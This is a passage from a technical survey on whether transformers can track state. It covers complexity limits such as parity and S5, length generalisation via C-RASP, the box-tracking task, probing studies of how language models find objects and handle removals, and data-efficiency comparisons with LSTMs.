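Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions. Hahn proved that, in these models, changing any one symbol except the last changes the final vector by an amount proportional to at most 1/n, where n is the input length. For example, flipping one bit in a plain average of n bits changes the result by 0.1 when n is 10 and by 0.001 when n is 1,000. Two long strings that differ in one such bit therefore produce almost the same vector, even though one has an odd number of ones and the other an even number. If the output depends smoothly on that vector, the model's predicted probabilities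 approach those of a random guess as the input gets longer.

This result limits a model's confidence, not its accuracy. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% barely improves on chance by the usual measure of loss, but its most likely answer is always correct. Hahn explains that he couldn't prove more because showing that soft attention must make errors on logical formulas would separate TC0 from NC1.

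In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) disproved a limit on accuracy for parity by constructing a transformer that recognises it perfectly. They also used layer normalisation to make the transformer's confidence as high as they liked. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard spread, so it can magnify a difference of 1/n back to a useful size. Hahn's bound assumes that this magnification is limited.

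### Why a solution can exist and still not last

A transformer can compute parity, but trained ones do badly on longer strings. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the problem to how strongly the answer depends on individual bits. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n.

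| Function | Question about the string | Average sensitivity at 3 bits | At n bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | Is the number of ones even? | 3 | n |
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | 1.5 | proportional to √n |
| First | Is the first bit a one? | 1 | 1 |

For majority on 3 bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes which symbol is more common. Each of the other six strings has two bits that change the answer when flipped, so the average sensitivity is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

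Hahn and Rofin then ask what happens if someone nudges all of a trained transformer's weights slightly in a random direction. They measure the average squared change in the output, a quantity called sharpness. For a transformer that answers with 1 or −1, they prove that on very long inputs

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity)/n − (a term that is tiny for wide models)

and that this holds however small the nudge is. For parity, the first term on the right is n/n = 1. A model that gave up and always answered 0 would also have an average squared error of 1, so even a minute change in the weights eventually does about as much damage as giving up. For majority, the first term is proportional to √n/n, which goes to zero, so the theorem predicts no such problem.

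A simple counter shows how this can happen. Suppose a network estimates the number of ones, rounds to the nearest whole number and checks whether the result is odd. If its estimate is 0.1% too high, it is off by at most 0.03 on a string of 30 bits, and rounding removes the error. On a string of 1,000 ones it is off by one, so the answer is wrong. Training on short strings would not correct the 0.1% error, because the model already gets every short string right.

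Transformers may be able to represent parity at every length but still not learn a solution that works on strings longer than those in training. The correct weights are isolated points, and many nearby weights also fit the short training strings but fail on longer ones. A recurrent network that flips a stored sign at each 1 in the input avoids this problem because it never has to recover a small difference from an average.

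Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theory, but they tested it only on strings of 4 to 30 bits. They trained transformers from ten random starts at each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and barely changed. In 39 successful runs at length 25, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. They left out runs that never learned the task, so the results don't show how often training finds a solution.

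Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives no exact result for inputs of moderate length, and it describes the solutions but not how training reaches them. It also applies to encoders, in which each position can attend to the whole input. In language models, positions can attend only to earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether that changes the limits.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more specific reason for failures on parity. In their construction, the feed-forward network has to learn separately whether each possible count of ones is odd or even. In training strings of 100 random bits, the number of ones has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so nearly all strings have between 35 and 65 ones. The network would not have learned whether a count of 80 is odd or even. This explains why their models got worse when the proportion of ones changed.

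### What a few layers can do

The results so far concern transformers of fixed depth on inputs of unlimited length. The limit for S5 no longer applies if the depth can grow slowly with the length. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with depth proportional to log T can track any finite automaton through T updates, and that its width depends on the number of states but not on T.

Pairwise merging achieves this even when the order of the updates matters. One example is a sequence of eight swaps among five cups: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, then 1 and 2 again. Each merged update can be written as a list of where the balls that start under cups 1 to 5 end up.

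| Merging round | Updates merged | Balls from cups 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 end under |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 |

For the last row, updates 1 to 4 move the ball from cup 1 to cup 4, and updates 5 to 8 move a ball from cup 4 to cup 1, so the first ball ends where it began. Attention brings the two lists together, and the feed-forward network combines them. Eight updates therefore take three rounds.

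Mozer and colleagues cite a later proof that a depth proportional to log n is necessary and sufficient to simulate automata in general on inputs of up to n symbols. They add that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them.

For soluble automata, the depth doesn't have to grow at all. For example, a light might have one button that flips it and another that turns it off. After flip, off, flip, flip, flip, the light is on, because it has been flipped an odd number of times (three) since it was last turned off. A transformer can work this out without tracking the light step by step. One layer counts the flips up to each position, giving 4 at the end and 1 at the "off" press. The next layer looks up the count at the most recent "off" and subtracts it from the final count, giving 3.

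Liu and colleagues generalise this using Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that any finite automaton can be built from a chain of simpler ones. A soluble automaton needs only two kinds of parts: counters that wrap around after a prime number of steps, and memory cells that a new value overwrites. Attention handles the counters by averaging and the memory cells by looking up the latest write. The network's depth depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. Its width, however, can grow exponentially with the number of states, and part of it also grows with the input length, because the feed-forward network has to store an answer for each possible count.

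Some automata have even shorter solutions. One example is a robot on a line of squares with a wall at each end, which stays put if told to move into a wall. Counting left and right moves can give the wrong position, because moves into a wall have no effect. But the robot's position is easy to compute from the last time it was at a wall, and Liu and colleagues give a two-layer solution for a line of any length. In a model trained on this task, they found attention heads that picked out the most recent wall.

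Training can find solutions of this kind, at least at a fixed length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 updates. For every automaton, the best model was over 99% accurate on new sequences of that length. The automata included S5, for which seven rounds of merging would be enough. But training was unstable. These figures are for the best of 20 runs, and a model's worst runs could be much less accurate.

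Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers transformers needed to reach 90% accuracy as sequences got longer. They compared three problems, each with 60 possible updates: A5, which is not soluble; a soluble problem that combines even reorderings of four objects with a counter modulo 5; and addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. Transformers needed more layers on longer sequences for A5, as the theory predicts, but also for the soluble problem with four objects, which constant-depth circuits can solve.

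So a transformer may need more depth for longer inputs for reasons other than the TC0 limit. Training may have failed to find a constant-depth solution that exists. Or an ordinary transformer of fixed size may be unable to express the solution at every length, since Liu and colleagues' construction gets wider as inputs get longer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* lists whether a fixed size is enough as an open question for standard attention, but proves that the idealised attention with equal weights on tied positions can handle every soluble problem.

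### Finite lengths, single passes and ordinary text

The S5 argument doesn't give a length at which any particular model must fail. If each layer can do one round of merging, forty layers can handle 2⁴⁰ updates, or about a trillion, far more than any real text contains. Failures observed after dozens of updates must therefore have other causes, such as training that didn't produce the merging solution or a network too narrow to implement it. Depth alone probably doesn't explain why Jung and colleagues' seven-layer transformer failed on 20 to 40 swaps. Merging 40 swaps takes only six rounds, although that leaves one layer to read the input and write the answer.

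The argument also concerns perfect solutions, but for S5 it can be extended to transformers that make some mistakes. Given any sequence of reorderings, one can insert a random reordering after each step and undo it just before the next. Merging each step with the insertions next to it gives a sequence that looks completely random, but from which the original answer can still be recovered. A model that is right on more than half of all random sequences could therefore solve any given sequence by taking a majority vote over many versions randomized in this way. If the conjecture holds in a slightly stronger form, for circuits that can differ freely from one length to the next, then no fixed transformer can stay above 50% accuracy on random S5 sequences as they get longer.

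This reasoning applies only to sequences in which all 120 reorderings are equally likely at each step. Real updates are rarely like that, so a model could do very well on the sequences people write while failing on random ones.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also applies only to a transformer that answers in one pass. They note that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, so it doesn't limit chain of thought in the same way. Replacing attention with a recurrent layer isn't necessarily enough, since Merrill and colleagues proved the same TC0 limit for state-space layers with diagonal transition matrices, such as Mamba's.

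Finally, these theorems have little bearing on how well a model predicts ordinary text, where few words depend on the exact result of a long series of updates. Hahn took the success of transformers as a sign that models too weak for the standard formal languages can still approximate natural language well. Hahn and Rofin similarly suggest that a bias towards low-sensitivity functions, which depend on few symbols, may even help if real data has the same property. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model combining attention with recurrent layers learned more efficiently than a comparable transformer, but acknowledge that it isn't obvious why solving more formal problems should improve performance on unrelated tasks.

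## Which kind of state tracking is the box task, and which limits reach it?

The S5 argument shows a limit on transformers only for tasks as hard as tracking every reordering of five objects, and much state tracking is easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* divides state tracking into four levels, each corresponding to a way of assigning values to variables in a program.

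| Level | Line of code | Effect | Part it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | sets a value that can never change | latch |
| Aperiodic | `x = 2` | overwrites the old value | memory cell |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | computes the new value from the old one | counter modulo a prime |
| General | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | swaps two values | larger groups, such as A5 |

At the r-trivial level, a system never returns to a state it has left. A checklist works this way if nobody can untick an item. At the aperiodic level, values can change back and forth, but repeating any fixed sequence of updates eventually has no further effect. For example, setting x to 2 twice has the same effect as setting it once.

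Updates at the other two levels can cycle. If x wraps around after 9, like a one-digit counter, then adding 5 twice returns it to its starting value. Some wrap-around is necessary because the hierarchy covers only systems with finitely many states. As with the shuffled cups, swaps take a task beyond the soluble level only when there are at least five things to swap.

The last column of the table lists what each level adds to the chains of simple machines in Krohn and Rhodes's theorem. Each machine's update can depend on the input and the states of earlier machines in the chain, but not later ones. For example, suppose anyone can change the date on a form until someone signs it. A latch, which can switch only once, records whether the form has been signed. A memory cell holds the latest date and stops changing once the latch has switched. Latches alone are enough for every r-trivial problem,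 and memory cells are enough for every aperiodic one. The general level needs groups that no chain of counters and memory cells can reproduce.

Real code seems to involve both easy and hard levels. The hierarchy paper took Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and measured the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. This share was very low for many functions, which is typical of r-trivial and aperiodic problems, and very high for many others, which is typical of the soluble and general levels.

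### When the story names the object

The paper doesn't place the box task in its hierarchy, so the classification here is an inference from the definitions.

In Kim and Schuster's base version, every operation names the objects it affects, so we can treat each object as a variable whose value is its location. "Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3" becomes `key = 3`, and "Remove the key from Box 3" becomes `key = none`. Sentences that don't mention the key don't change its variable. A whole story is a collection of memory cells, one for each object, so the task is aperiodic.

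Only the moves take the box task past the r-trivial level. With puts and removals alone, each object would enter a box at most once and leave it at most once, because a removed object never returns in these stories. With moves, the key can go from Box 2 to Box 3 and back again.

So the S5 argument doesn't apply to the base version. The base version's word problem is in TC0, so a transformer might solve it at every length even if TC0 and NC1 differ. Hahn and Rofin's result about parity doesn't apply either. Changing one sentence in the middle of a story rarely affects where the key ends up, since only the last sentence to name the key matters. For aperiodic problems, sensitivity grows more slowly than the length of the input, so their lower bound on sharpness shrinks to zero as the input gets longer.

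All of this relies on the rule that a story contains only possible operations. If stories could also contain impossible moves, which had no effect, "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3" would mean "if the key is in Box 1, move it to Box 3", and a reader would need to know where the key was. Suppose the key does not start in Box 3, and the next sentences are "Move the key from Box 2 to Box 1" and "Move the key from Box 3 to Box 2". After all three moves, a key that started in Box 1 is in Box 2, and vice versa. With five possible boxes and a spare, sentences like these could produce every reordering of the five locations, so tracking a single key would be at the general level.

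### When the story moves a whole box

Kim and Schuster's MoveContents version has this difficulty even though all its operations are possible, because some of them move a box's entire contents without naming any object. If Box 3 is empty, three such moves can swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2.

| Contents moved | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | apple | key | empty |
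| From Box 1 to Box 3 | empty | key | apple |
| From Box 2 to Box 1 | key | empty | apple |
| From Box 3 to Box 2 | key | apple | empty |

Swaps can produce any reordering, so five full boxes and one empty box are enough to build the S5 word problem, and the task has seven boxes. MoveContents is therefore at the general level, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed transformer can solve it at every length.

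If the text named the objects, the same three moves would be easy to follow: the apple goes to Box 3, the key to Box 1 and the apple to Box 2. The level therefore depends on both the events and how the text describes them. The hierarchy paper uses this in its benchmark to turn a hard problem into an aperiodic one, replacing each swap with the values that the swap would have copied. In one format, about people in rooms, "Alice enters the canteen" overwrites Alice's location with a stated value, but "Alice moves to Carol's current location" requires knowing where Carol is.

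AmbiRef, the version in which a sentence can say "the guitar" without giving its colour, is also harder than the base version. With one red guitar and one blue one, three moves described this way can swap the two guitars. To find the red one, a model then has to track whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is parity. Five guitars of different colours would be enough to encode S5.

These are worst cases, and random stories are easier. MoveContents stories still contain ordinary operations, and each one that names an object gives that object's current location. Moving a box's contents into an occupied box also merges the two sets of objects, which leaves fewer sets to track.

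### Limits that depend on precision

Even the aperiodic level can be too hard for a transformer on inputs of unlimited length. It depends on how precisely the transformer computes.

| Precision | Finite-state problems that softmax transformers can solve at every length |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed number of bits everywhere | about the r-trivial level |
| Fixed, except inside the sums that attention computes ("mixed") | some aperiodic problems but not all |
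| Bits grow with the logarithm of the input length | at most the soluble level, if TC0 and NC1 differ |

An attention head with a fixed number of bits can still check whether a particular token has occurred in the text so far, which is all a latch requires. Finding the latest of many writes is harder, because a fixed number of bits can't give every position in an arbitrarily long text its own label.

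The limit in the table is approximate because its exact value depends on rounding. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats attention as two running sums, one of weighted values and one of the weights, and divides the first by the second at the end. Floating-point sums can lose small additions. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. A new token's weight can therefore be lost from a large sum of weights while its weighted value still changes the other sum, which may have stayed small because positive and negative values cancelled.

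This side effect of rounding gives attention a kind of rewritable memory. Nowak and colleagues prove that a transformer that computes sums in the ordinary left-to-right order can handle some tasks at the aperiodic level, while one with a sharper form of attention is limited to the r-trivial level. Neither can compute parity for inputs of every length, however many layers it has. Their proof covers transformers without position vectors, so it doesn't rule out the parity constructions that use positions or more precise numbers.

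The fixed-precision limit applies to the base box task only in very long stories. In a story with 26 operations, an object can enter the same box at most 14 times, including its placement in the opening description, and 16-bit numbers can easily represent that count.

### C-RASP and length generalisation

The mixed-precision row matters more for the box task because mixed-precision transformers can solve exactly the same problems as programs in C-RASP, a small programming language. Researchers use C-RASP to predict whether a transformer trained on short inputs will work on longer ones.

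Each line of a C-RASP program computes either a true-or-false value or a whole number at every position in the text. A line can check which token is at the position, combine earlier lines with "and" and "not", count how many positions so far satisfy some condition, or add, subtract and compare counts. Some versions also allow a few uses of position, such as checking the previous token. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a program that checks whether a string contains "ab". The program marks every b that comes straight after an a, counts the marks, and accepts if there is at least one.

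C-RASP has no operation for looking up the most recent position that satisfies a condition. Huang and colleagues prove that, as a result, it can't solve even a very simple aperiodic problem. Each symbol in a text turns a switch on, turns it off or does nothing, and the task is to determine whether the switch ends up on. The sequences "on, off" and "off, on" have the same symbol counts but different answers. Counting at intermediate positions helps with short sequences, but no C-RASP program works at every length.

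Their main theorem connects these programs with length generalisation. For each length n, an idealised training procedure takes the transformers that are right on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on layers, heads, precision, large weights and position-based attention between distant tokens. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the chosen transformer is right on every input up to length n once n is large enough. This is because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms, and long enough training inputs rule out every wrong one.

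Real training doesn't work like this, but the predictions have mostly held up. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 finite-state problems with inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 problems that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 125 problems and 500 symbols, with a similar result. It chose settings by accuracy on the longest inputs and plotted the best run for each problem, so its results show what training can find, but not what it usually finds. Contrary to the predictions, transformers in the hierarchy paper's experiments lost accuracy beyond their training lengths even on r-trivial problems, all of which have C-RASP programs.

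The base box task resembles the switch problem because the latest sentence about an object gives its location. The sentences also name the box that the object leaves, so a program only has to count arrivals and departures. These alternate for each box, since the key, for example, can't enter Box 3 twice without leaving it in between.

| Sentence | Arrivals in Box 3 | Departures from Box 3 | Difference |
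| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start: the key is in Box 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move the key from Box 3 to Box 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Move the key from Box 5 to Box 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The key is in Box 3 exactly when the difference is 1. With 100 objects and seven boxes, a program needs 700 such differences, however long the story is. Yang and colleagues prove that every finite-state problem C-RASP can solve is built from alternating patterns like this one and nested versions of them with a fixed depth.

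C-RASP therefore predicts that transformers can generalise to longer stories in the base version. The prediction would change if the sentences left out the source, as in "Move the key to Box 3", because a program could no longer count departures directly and the task would contain the switch problem.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training stories must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but notes that no general method can compute the required length. Huang and colleagues' proof also covers only transformers that learn a separate vector for each position or use no position vectors, whereas most current language models use other schemes.

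### Is 26 operations long enough to matter?

We can infer little about 26 operations from results about unlimited lengths. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* gives a bound for finite lengths. If each of n changes depends on the result of the one before, a transformer needs at least log₂(n + 1) attention layers, rounded up. The proof assumes that one layer can only connect pieces of information that are already directly linked, so the reach along the chain roughly doubles with each layer, as in pairwise merging.

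The bound is three layers for 6 changes and five for 26. The bound for the longest test stories in *Flash PD-SSM* is therefore only two layers higher than for its longest training stories, even if every operation depends on the previous one. The base version has no such chain, because a model can find the key without working out where it was before.

An experiment in the chain-attention paper gives some support for the bound. A model had to follow references back through 16 blocks of numbers. The longest chain had 15 steps, for which the bound is four layers. Average accuracy was 49.9% with one layer, 77.6% with two and 90.9% with three. Transformers needed four or five layers to reach 100%.

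The models in *Flash PD-SSM* are much deeper than five layers, but they aren't pure transformers. Granite 4 and Nemotron-H consist mostly of Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers in between. Under the bound's assumption, four attention layers could follow a chain of at most 15 changes, but the Mamba-2 layers also carry information between positions. The errors at 26 operations are therefore unlikely to come from having too few layers.

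If the stories keep the base wording, none of these theorems prevents a transformer from answering every question correctly at 26 operations. Errors would more likely come from learning a wrong rule that fits the training stories, which have at most 6 operations. Suppose a story starts with 14 objects, the three operations are equally common, and the program picks objects and boxes at random. An object then returns to a box it has left in only about 2% of stories with 6 operations, compared with roughly 30% of those with 26. A model that wrongly assumes objects never return to a box they have left would make almost no mistakes in training. This error alone wouldn't lower the model's score much, because it affects few of the questions in a story, but other wrong rules may fit the training stories just as well.

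If the stories include moves of whole boxes, the S5 argument applies in principle. But a failure at 26 operations wouldn't confirm it, since merging handles 26 updates in five rounds.

Other experiments would reveal more about architecture. Training on stories with 26 operations would show whether a model can fit them. Varying the number of layers would show whether longer chains need more depth. Swapping one kind of layer for another while keeping the training data the same would show which architecture is more likely to learn a rule that works on longer stories, although the two could differ even if both can represent the right rule. The wording should also vary, because *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests that naming every object may make models less likely to update a state step by step. A test without names could therefore favour a different kind of solution.

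## How do trained transformers track state, and why does it break on longer inputs?

A reader can follow a box story by updating a mental picture of the boxes after every sentence, or by waiting for the question and then searching the story for the relevant sentences. Both methods usually give the same answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one a language model uses. Researchers examine the vectors inside the model to find out.

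### Looking for a running state

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* does this with linear probes, mostly on CodeLlama-13B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the story, such as whether the watch is in Box 1, from a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's vectors. If a trained probe also works on new stories, the vector contains that fact in an easily readable form, although the model may not use it.

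Each prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and the probes read the vector at "the". By then the model has processed the whole story, so if it had tracked all seven boxes, that vector could encode the location of every object.

| Question for the probe | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy on CodeLlama-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which box is this object in, if any? | about 0.12 | below 0.3 |
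| Is this object in the queried box? | about 0.5 | near 0.9 |

The paper concludes that the model gathers facts about the queried box once it reaches the question, instead of updating the state of every box as it reads. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The figure of 0.9 is only slightly better than the score of around 86% that a probe would get by always answering "no". This is because the figure covers only objects that the story mentions, and at most about one in seven of those is in the queried box. Two other figures are more informative: the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of their "yes" answers were right.

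A transformer could also store a running state earlier in the text, for example at the box number in each operation. Probes at that position predicted whether each object was in the box after the operation. Their accuracy was 88%, but they found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted to be there actually were. For Llama-3.1-70B, the last two figures were 51% and 15%.

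The model might still apply the operations one at a time after reading the question, using one layer for each. Suppose Box 1 starts with a peach, then gains a watch, then an apple. If so, the state with only the peach and the watch should be readable in a lower layer than the final state. The researchers trained probes for such earlier states, but in both models these states were most readable at about the same layers as the final one, probably because they share most of their contents with it.

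These results don't completely rule out a running state, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. CodeLlama-13B also tracks state poorly: with this prompt, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one relevant operation. But the layer-by-layer analysis used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so it doesn't just describe their mistakes.

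### How a model finds the right object

When a story contains "Put the watch into Box 1", CodeLlama-13B finds the watch through a chain of lookups. Attention heads at the box number in that sentence record the watch's position in the order of objects. When the question mentions Box 1, other heads retrieve that position from the earlier mention. Heads at the last word of the prompt then use the position to find the word "watch" and copy it.

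The researchers tested this by replacing vectors at the last word with vectors from a story that had other objects in a different order. Replacing them in the middle layers could make the model name whichever objects in the original story stood at the other story's positions. So these heads pass along a position rather than a name.

The model uses similar lookups for the opening description, but it often fails to combine a box's original contents with later changes. After a single put operation, it gave the box's full contents only about 19% of the time. It often named only the original objects or only the new one.

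*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found a similar process in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In its stories, three boxes hold a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and one sentence swaps the contents of two boxes without naming the objects. The models applied the swap mainly when they looked up the answer, by switching which box's original contents to retrieve. Information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the answer, whereas it should have passed through the sock's new box if the models had updated their state at the swap.

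In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy on this task. Random sets of 38 heads reached 34%, which is about chance with three objects. Oh and Demberg found consistent results when they added a distracting swap. These stories are too simple to show how a model would handle twenty swaps, each of which changes the effect of the next.

### The remove tag

Removals are harder to handle by lookup, because the word "jar" stays in the text after the jar has left its box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* compared the model's predictions with and without a removal sentence, and found that adding one made the removed object less likely relative to the other objects in the story. This also happened, more weakly, when the question was about a different box from the one the object had been in.

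When a sentence said that an object was removed from a box, probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number. To see which signal the model uses, the researchers erased the part of each vector that the probe relied on. Erasing it at the object's name, in the early layers, made CodeLlama-13B list the removed object again along with the box's other contents, but erasing it at the box number did not.

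The paper calls this signal at the object's name a remove tag. The tag doesn't depend on the box, so it suppresses the object in every box. A move puts a remove tag at the object's name and a separate signal at the destination's box number to mark the object as present there.

The original box stories never expose this problem, so the researchers wrote new stories of three kinds, 300 of each. In each one, the right answer includes the object that the story removes.

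| Story | CodeLlama-13B leaves it out | Llama-3.1-70B leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3, but the story removes it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the story removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The story removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The story about the hat is the least convincing of these tests, because a reader might reasonably assume that "Box 0" was a slip and that the hat really is gone. The test with two pills doesn't have this ambiguity, and CodeLlama-13B still left out the remaining pill more than half the time.

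Some of these errors could be ordinary mistakes by a weak model. But when the researchers erased the remove tag in stories where CodeLlama-13B had failed, the missing object came back in 66% of the hat stories and 73% of the pill stories. The tag therefore seems to cause most of these failures. The repair worked in only 24% of the peach stories, probably because the model also has to recognise that the put came after the removal. For Llama-3.1-70B, the repair rates were 59% for the hat and 74% for the pill. (Its 50% for the peach comes from only about three failures.)

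Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on the peach, so it must use the order of operations to some extent, and the remove tag only partly describes how it handles removals. The tag doesn't seem to come from training on code, since Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also suppressed objects removed from other boxes. Adding two solved examples to the prompt changed some of the finer patterns in CodeLlama-13B, so a model's method may depend on the prompt.

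### Combining updates in pairs

Transformers can learn a more systematic method when lookups aren't enough. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models from two older transformer families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on reorderings of three or five objects. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. They generated a million sequences of 100 reorderings and used 90% of the sequences to train the models to give the arrangement after each reordering.

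Researchers worked out each model's method by running it on two sequences that differed only in the first reordering. At a chosen layer, they copied the vectors for the first few positions from one run into the other, then checked whether the second run's final answer changed to match the first's. The number of positions they had to copy grew exponentially with depth. This fits the pairwise merging described earlier, in which each layer doubles the number of updates combined so far. If a model applied one reordering per layer, the number would grow by only one at each layer.

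Some models used pairwise merging for the whole answer, while others first used a shortcut to find whether the final arrangement was odd or even. A reordering is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise, and the final arrangement is odd only if the sequence contains an odd number of odd reorderings. A model can therefore count the odd reorderings to rule out half of the possible arrangements (three of six for three objects, or 60 of 120 for five). The second group then used pairwise merging to choose among the rest.

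Li and colleagues found signs of both stages in the models that used this parity-based method. With three objects, probes at about the second layer assigned the right arrangement a probability of one third, as expected if the model had ruled out only three of the six possible arrangements. One attention head attended significantly more to odd reorderings than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model that used only pairwise merging, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths.

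The two methods also generalised differently. All the models were almost perfect up to some length, usually close to the training length, and then got worse quickly. Models that used the parity-based method could still tell whether an arrangement was odd or even at lengths where they no longer got the arrangement right. In models that used only pairwise merging, both abilities failed at the same, usually greater, length. The likely weak point of the parity-based method is its second stage, which Li and colleagues describe as brittle and possibly based on memorisation.

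In another experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on 10 steps, then 25, then 50, then 100. All five learned 25 steps perfectly. The two that used only pairwise merging extended it to 50 steps, but the three that used the parity-based method did not.

Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, and sometimes changing only the order of the training examples switched it. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned pairwise merging, Pythia models trained from scratch usually learned the parity-based method, and GPT-2 models were about evenly split. Model size mattered little. Training a model first to predict only parity (odd or even) reliably led to the parity-based method.

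Even pairwise merging broke down near the training length, probably because training never required more rounds of merging. Seven rounds are enough for 100 updates, and an eighth would require a position to attend 128 places back, further than any training sequence goes. Too few layers can't be the reason, since Pythia-160M has 12, enough in principle to merge 4,096 updates.

### Why the two sets of models differ

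The box models retrieved facts in parallel, while the models trained on reorderings merged updates across layers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* attributes this difference mainly to the wording of the tasks. Box operations name their objects, which gives the model something to look up, while a list of reorderings does not.

Oh and Demberg's swaps complicate this explanation, since they don't name the objects either and the models still didn't compute the answer until they reached the question. But only one swap was relevant, so there was nothing to merge. A proper test would give a pretrained model many swaps in plain English.

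The training also differed. Li and colleagues gave their models the correct arrangement after every step, so the models had to work out a state at every position. The box models had no training on the task, and ordinary text rarely requires a complete list of what is where. Li and colleagues leave open whether models also use the methods they found when reading natural language.

In both cases, the researchers found no transformer that calculates each state from the one before. The models trained on reorderings have the current arrangement at every position, but they reach it by merging updates rather than changing the previous arrangement.

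### How much data each architecture needs

A method that reuses one update rule at every step should need little data, because every step of every example provides training data for that rule. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* tests this in more than 200,000 training runs. Most runs use modular addition, in which a model adds numbers and finds the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus (a modulus of 2 gives parity).

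The paper measures the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates, each with five random starting points) learns the task. This part of the study is in-distribution, so it doesn't test inputs longer than those in training.

The researchers also varied how many of the intermediate steps the training data showed. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the running totals modulo 2 are 1, 1, 0, 1. The data could show only the final total, all the running totals listed after the whole input, or each running total alongside its bit. For parity, with input lengths spread evenly from 2 bits to a maximum, the models needed the following numbers of training examples.

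| Model | Totals in the training data | Up to 5 bits | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | final total only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| Transformer | running totals after the input | 36 | 198 | 744 | 1,000 |
| Transformer | running total at each bit | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM | final total only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM | running totals after the input | 45 | 692 | 13,400 | 37,100 |
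| LSTM | running total at each bit | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

When trained on just the final totals, the six-layer transformer never learned parity for strings of up to 20 bits, even with nearly all of the roughly 2.1 million such strings in its training set. The one-layer LSTM needed 64 training strings to learn the task.

When the examples included the running total at each bit, the LSTM needed only two to four of them to learn parity. So few can be enough because the rule for parity covers only four combinations of the total so far (odd or even) and the next bit (0 or 1), and a single string of 30 bits will usually contain all four. A state-space layer with an unrestricted transition matrix did about as well, needing one to three examples.

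Larger moduli are harder. With a modulus of 5 and lengths up to 20, the transformer needed about 2 million examples that included a running total at each number, while the LSTM needed 80.

The advantage reversed when the running totals came after the input. The transformer could look back at the input and the totals it had already written, but the recurrent models had to reproduce the whole series from a fixed-size state. In this format, the LSTM needed 37,100 examples to learn parity on inputs of up to 30 bits, compared with 1,000 for the transformer. Recurrent layers therefore need less training data only when they output the state as they read the input or at the end.

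### Separate solutions for separate lengths

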